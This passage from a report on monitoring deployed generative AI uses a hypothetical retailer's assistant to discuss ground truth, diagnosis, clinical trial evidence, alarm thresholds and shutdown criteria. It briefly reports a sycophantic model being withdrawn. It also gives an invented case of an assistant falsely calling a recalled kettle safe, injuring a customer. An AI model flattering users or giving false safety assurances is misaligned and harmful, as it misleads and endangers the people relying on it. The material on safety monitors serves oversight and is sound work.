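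A reviewer may be unable to tell whether an AI system's answer is true. NIST's workshop participants complained of a lack of good ground truth, meaning reliable answers to check against. Organisations without it often rely on proxies, such as a shift in the kinds of questions people ask or a score from an automated judge. Naveed and colleagues conclude that existing methods are better at finding visible changes than at establishing whether those changes do harm. Asking users directly is difficult too. One participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

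This objection is more serious in some subjects than in others. The retailer wrote its own return policy, so a reviewer can usually settle a question about deadlines in minutes, and the retailer can use labelled answers to correct for an imperfect judge. Clinical errors are harder to judge. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), two physicians independently rated each of 1,387 visits to clinics in Nairobi. Their agreement on whether a visit contained a clinical error was low, with kappas of 0.22 to 0.29. A larger sample would make such an error rate more precise, but it would not settle what counts as an error.

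Practitioners also asked whether anyone had established a baseline, the normal level against which to judge a change. A baseline takes little effort to record before a change and often can't be reconstructed afterwards, so the retailer should start sampling before it needs the result.

Naveed and colleagues found that the most common problem, reported by 31 of their 94 sources, was working out which component of a system was at fault. They divide a system into five layers: data preparation, the model, the steps an AI agent takes, the computers that run everything, and the application where people use the output. No source monitored all five, and only eight monitored four. Software does much of the detecting and alerting, but people still do most of the diagnosis.

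The retailer can often contain the harm without fully understanding the fault, and replaying the same inputs on two versions of the system can show which change to undo. But a fault that nobody understands may come back with the next update or may already be affecting another topic.

A correct diagnosis prevents harm only if someone acts on it in time. Participants in NIST's workshops asked who could act on a finding, and said the plan for responding to a detected anomaly was unclear. Incentives can also discourage action. Participants described a culture of moving fast, and noted that suppliers have little reason to build monitoring that customers won't pay for. Naveed and colleagues counted 30 sources that reported unclear responsibilities or missing skills. Some harm also occurs before there is any evidence of it. OpenAI began withdrawing its excessively flattering model within days, but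 had already released it to all its users.

Some checks can act before a customer sees the answer. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks a safety score as the model writes and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold. The system can then stop the answer, ask a stronger model to check it, or call in a person. This helps with dangerous answers that software can recognise, but false alarms will make some customers wait unnecessarily. For slower problems, such as a gradual rise in wrong deadlines, the retailer needs to name a person with the authority to restrict the assistant, which it can do in an afternoon.

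### Whether monitoring has changed outcomes

There is little direct evidence that monitoring generative AI reduces harm. Of the 94 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 presented a monitoring approach or tool. Only nine evaluated it in live production, 24 reported tests on datasets or in other controlled conditions, and 45 reported no formal evaluation. The evaluations mostly measured technical qualities such as accuracy and speed, and rarely covered effects on people or businesses.

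The evidence on generative AI is even thinner. Of the 50 sources, 46 were grey literature, a category that includes preprints with careful experiments, but 33 of the 50 were websites for monitoring tools. One vendor, Sentry, says that more than 600 engineers at Anthropic use its product and that incidents are resolved 20–30% faster. Without a published comparison, a buyer can't tell how much of that improvement came from the product. Naveed and colleagues took only the first 200 results from Google and left out sources whose terms restricted research use, so they may have missed some evaluations. Companies may also have good internal results that they haven't published.

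Studies of individual deployments often do not measure outcomes either. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) examines how staff at Duke's hospitals used Scout, a tool for searching and summarising patient records, but it does not cover clinical outcomes.

The study of the Nairobi clinics comes closest to showing a benefit. Penda Health, which runs the clinics, gave a random half of its clinicians a tool that checks their notes during a visit and marks possible problems green, yellow or red. Managers tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning still in place. The tool ran silently for the other clinicians, which gave Penda a baseline.

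At first, 35–40% of visits ended in red in both groups, so clinicians were often missing or ignoring the warnings. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits ending in red fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the warnings and was 40% among the others. Independent physicians also rated the notes from a random sample of visits. Clinicians with the tool made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than those without it in the first month, and 12.7% fewer in the following seven weeks.

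The study makes it plausible that monitoring exposed a problem, managers fixed it and care improved, but it was not designed to test this. Penda randomly assigned access to the tool, not the monitoring of it, and the coaching and technical repairs overlapped. The 95% intervals for the two periods also overlap, at −3.0% to 11.1% and 6.8% to 18.3%. The physicians saw only written notes, so clinicians who learned to write fuller notes could have improved their ratings without treating patients better.

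Patients' own reports are inconclusive. Eight days after a visit, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than 40% of patients responded. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

A company that runs many assistants could run a better test by picking half of them at random, reviewing their answers weekly and fixing the faults it found. The other half would stay under its ordinary procedures, and separate reviewers would measure false answers and customer losses in both halves. Until somebody does this, the case for monitoring rests on reasoning and individual episodes, which justify spending money on it but not promising a particular reduction in harm.

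### Targets, blind spots and cost

NIST's participants raised Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its meaning once people are under pressure to improve it. Suppose the retailer rewards its product team for reducing thumbs-downs. The team could make the answers more accurate, but it could also hide the button in a menu or let the assistant tell customers what they want to hear. Any of these would improve the figure, so the retailer should judge the team by a random sample of answers that people outside the team draw and check.

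Penda ran this risk when it told clinicians how their red rates compared with their colleagues'. Korom and colleagues compared the colours with physicians' ratings. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended in red for treatment and 34% of those that ended in green. For the choice of diagnostic tests, they found errors in 29% of visits that ended in red and 31% of those that ended in green. Pressing clinicians to clear red warnings about tests might therefore have improved Penda's statistics without reducing errors. The retailer could make a similar comparison before it turns any automated score into a target.

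Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are plentiful instead of where the problem is likely to be. Dashboards are full of response times and thumbs-downs because software can count them easily. Automatic counts don't include omissions, such as an unmentioned return fee. To find these, reviewers need to ask what a customer would have wanted to know, as well as whether each sentence is true.

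Monitoring takes time, and participants said that some organisations avoid it because of its cost. The retailer's monthly sample of 500 answers and its misuse flags together take about 133 hours to review, which is most of a full-time job. Even a shop whose assistant gives only 2,000 answers a month would have to check about 400 of them to match the precision of the retailer's 500. It may do better to review only the topics on which a false answer could hurt somebody, and accept that it won't know its overall rate of false answers.

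### One month, four facts

In this invented month, the developer announces that it will soon retire the old model, and the retailer moves every customer to the new one on the first day. By the end of the month, the risk manager knows four things:

- Customers' reports of false answers fell from 690 to 635.
- Reviewers found 15 false answers in a random sample of 500 (3%), up from 10 in the previous month's sample (2%).
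- The assistant told a customer that a recalled kettle was safe, and the kettle burned them.
- The model changed.

Neither the head of sales nor the head of customer service has enough evidence yet to support their conclusion. The head of sales says the new model is better because complaints are down. The head of customer service says the old model must return because errors are up by half and somebody has been hurt.

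The fall in reports shouldn't reassure anyone, because customers may simply have noticed fewer of the false answers.

The samples suggest a rise but don't establish one. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about one percentage point to a rise of about three. If the true rate had stayed at 2.5%, two samples of 500 would still differ by at least five false answers about one time in three.

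The burn proves that the assistant can give dangerous reassurance, which justifies immediate action whatever the overall rate is. Staff should take over questions about recalls the same day, and the retailer should search its stored answers for other customers who need a warning. The timing is a reason to suspect the new model, but one incident can't show that it made such events more common. If the log contained two comparable incidents from the previous 24 months, any given month would have about an 8% chance of at least one, even with no change.

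The retailer can use a replay to test whether the new model is to blame, but must run it before the developer retires the old model. It should start with the injured customer's question, putting it to each model 200 times with the same prompt and help pages. If the old model never calls the kettle safe and the new one does so 12 times, chance is a very poor explanation and the new model is the likely cause. If both models call it safe about equally often, returning to the old model would not protect customers, and the retailer should examine the recall page and the search step instead.

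To compare the models' overall error rates, the retailer can put 1,570 of the month's questions to both models and have reviewers check the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Suppose 24 questions get wrong answers from both models, 8 from only the old one, and 24 from only the new one. The old model then has 32 errors (2.0%) and the new one has 48 (3.1%). If the models were equally reliable, a split as uneven as 8 to 24 would occur less than once in 100 such comparisons. The risk manager could then say that the new model gives more false answers to questions like these.

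The check would take about 260 hours, or $7,850 at $30 an hour. If 2% of false answers cost a customer money, $40 on average, then a rise in the false answer rate from 2% to 3% would add 10,000 false answers and $8,000 in customer losses each month. The check would be worth its price if it led to a repair that lasted more than a month. This estimate leaves out injuries, which is another reason to deal with the recall questions first.

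Returning to the old model would only be a temporary fix, because the developer is about to retire it. The better decision is to keep recall questions with staff, return to the old model for now, and use its remaining weeks to test a new prompt or a different successor. If the replay had shown no difference, the retailer could have kept the new model for everything except recalls.

### Setting thresholds in advance

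The two department heads would have had less to argue about if the retailer had agreed beforehand which results would lead to which action. A manager who sees the figures before agreeing to those rules can easily find a reason to treat the month as an exception.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) gives two ways to choose an alarm threshold. An organisation can set a limit on false alarms and catch as many real problems as that limit allows. Or it can assign a value to each detection and a cost to each false alarm, then choose the threshold with the highest benefit after subtracting the cost of monitoring. The paper covers monitors that read an AI agent's internal signals, but the reasoning also works for a monthly sample.

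Suppose the retailer's normal rate is 2% and it checks 500 answers a month:

| Raise an alert at | False alarms if the rate is still 2% | Chance of catching a rise to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 13 false answers | 21% of months | 74% |
| 16 false answers | 5% of months | 43% |

*The normal rate is invented. The calculation treats it as known exactly.*

The 15 false answers in the example would have set off an alert at a threshold of 13 but not at 16. The lower threshold is better if an alert leads only to a few extra days of checking. If an alert halts a product launch, the retailer may prefer 16 and accept that it will miss more real increases.

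The response should become stronger as the evidence or the possible harm grows:

| Response | Trigger | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 13 or more false answers in the monthly sample | Check more answers and compare versions within two weeks | Head of customer service |
| Restriction | One confirmed false answer that endangers someone | Staff take over the topic the same day | Manager on duty |
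| Withdrawal | Another dangerous answer despite the restriction, or 29 or more false answers in the sample | Switch the assistant off | Chief risk officer |

*All triggers are invented.*

If 29 of 500 answers are false, the whole 95% interval for the system's error rate lies above the staff's rate of 4%, so customers would probably get fewer false answers from staff. A single injury triggers restriction without a statistical test, because waiting for a second would be indefensible.

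Official guidance supports this approach but doesn't supply the numbers. According to myctrl.tools, which reposts NIST's Profile, organisations should establish specific criteria for deactivating a system and review them regularly (action MG-2.4-004). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced revised guidance from three US bank regulators in April. That guidance excludes generative AI as too new and fast-changing, as American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out.

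Thresholds also need maintenance. Naveed and colleagues recommend checking a threshold on data from a later period than the data used to set it, and reviewing it when the system changes. In an experiment in *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), researchers replaced one small model with another. The new model's miss rate averaged 9.9% when they calibrated it on fresh data, just within the 10% target, but rose to 16.4% when they reused the old model's scores. The retailer's automated judge also needs checking on fresh data after a model update.

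The retailer should also decide in advance on the conditions for lifting a restriction on the assistant. For recall questions, it might require 1,000 test answers with no false assurance of safety. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If customers ask 2,000 recall questions a month, that could mean up to six dangerous answers a month. The risk manager may reasonably decide to leave those questions with staff permanently.
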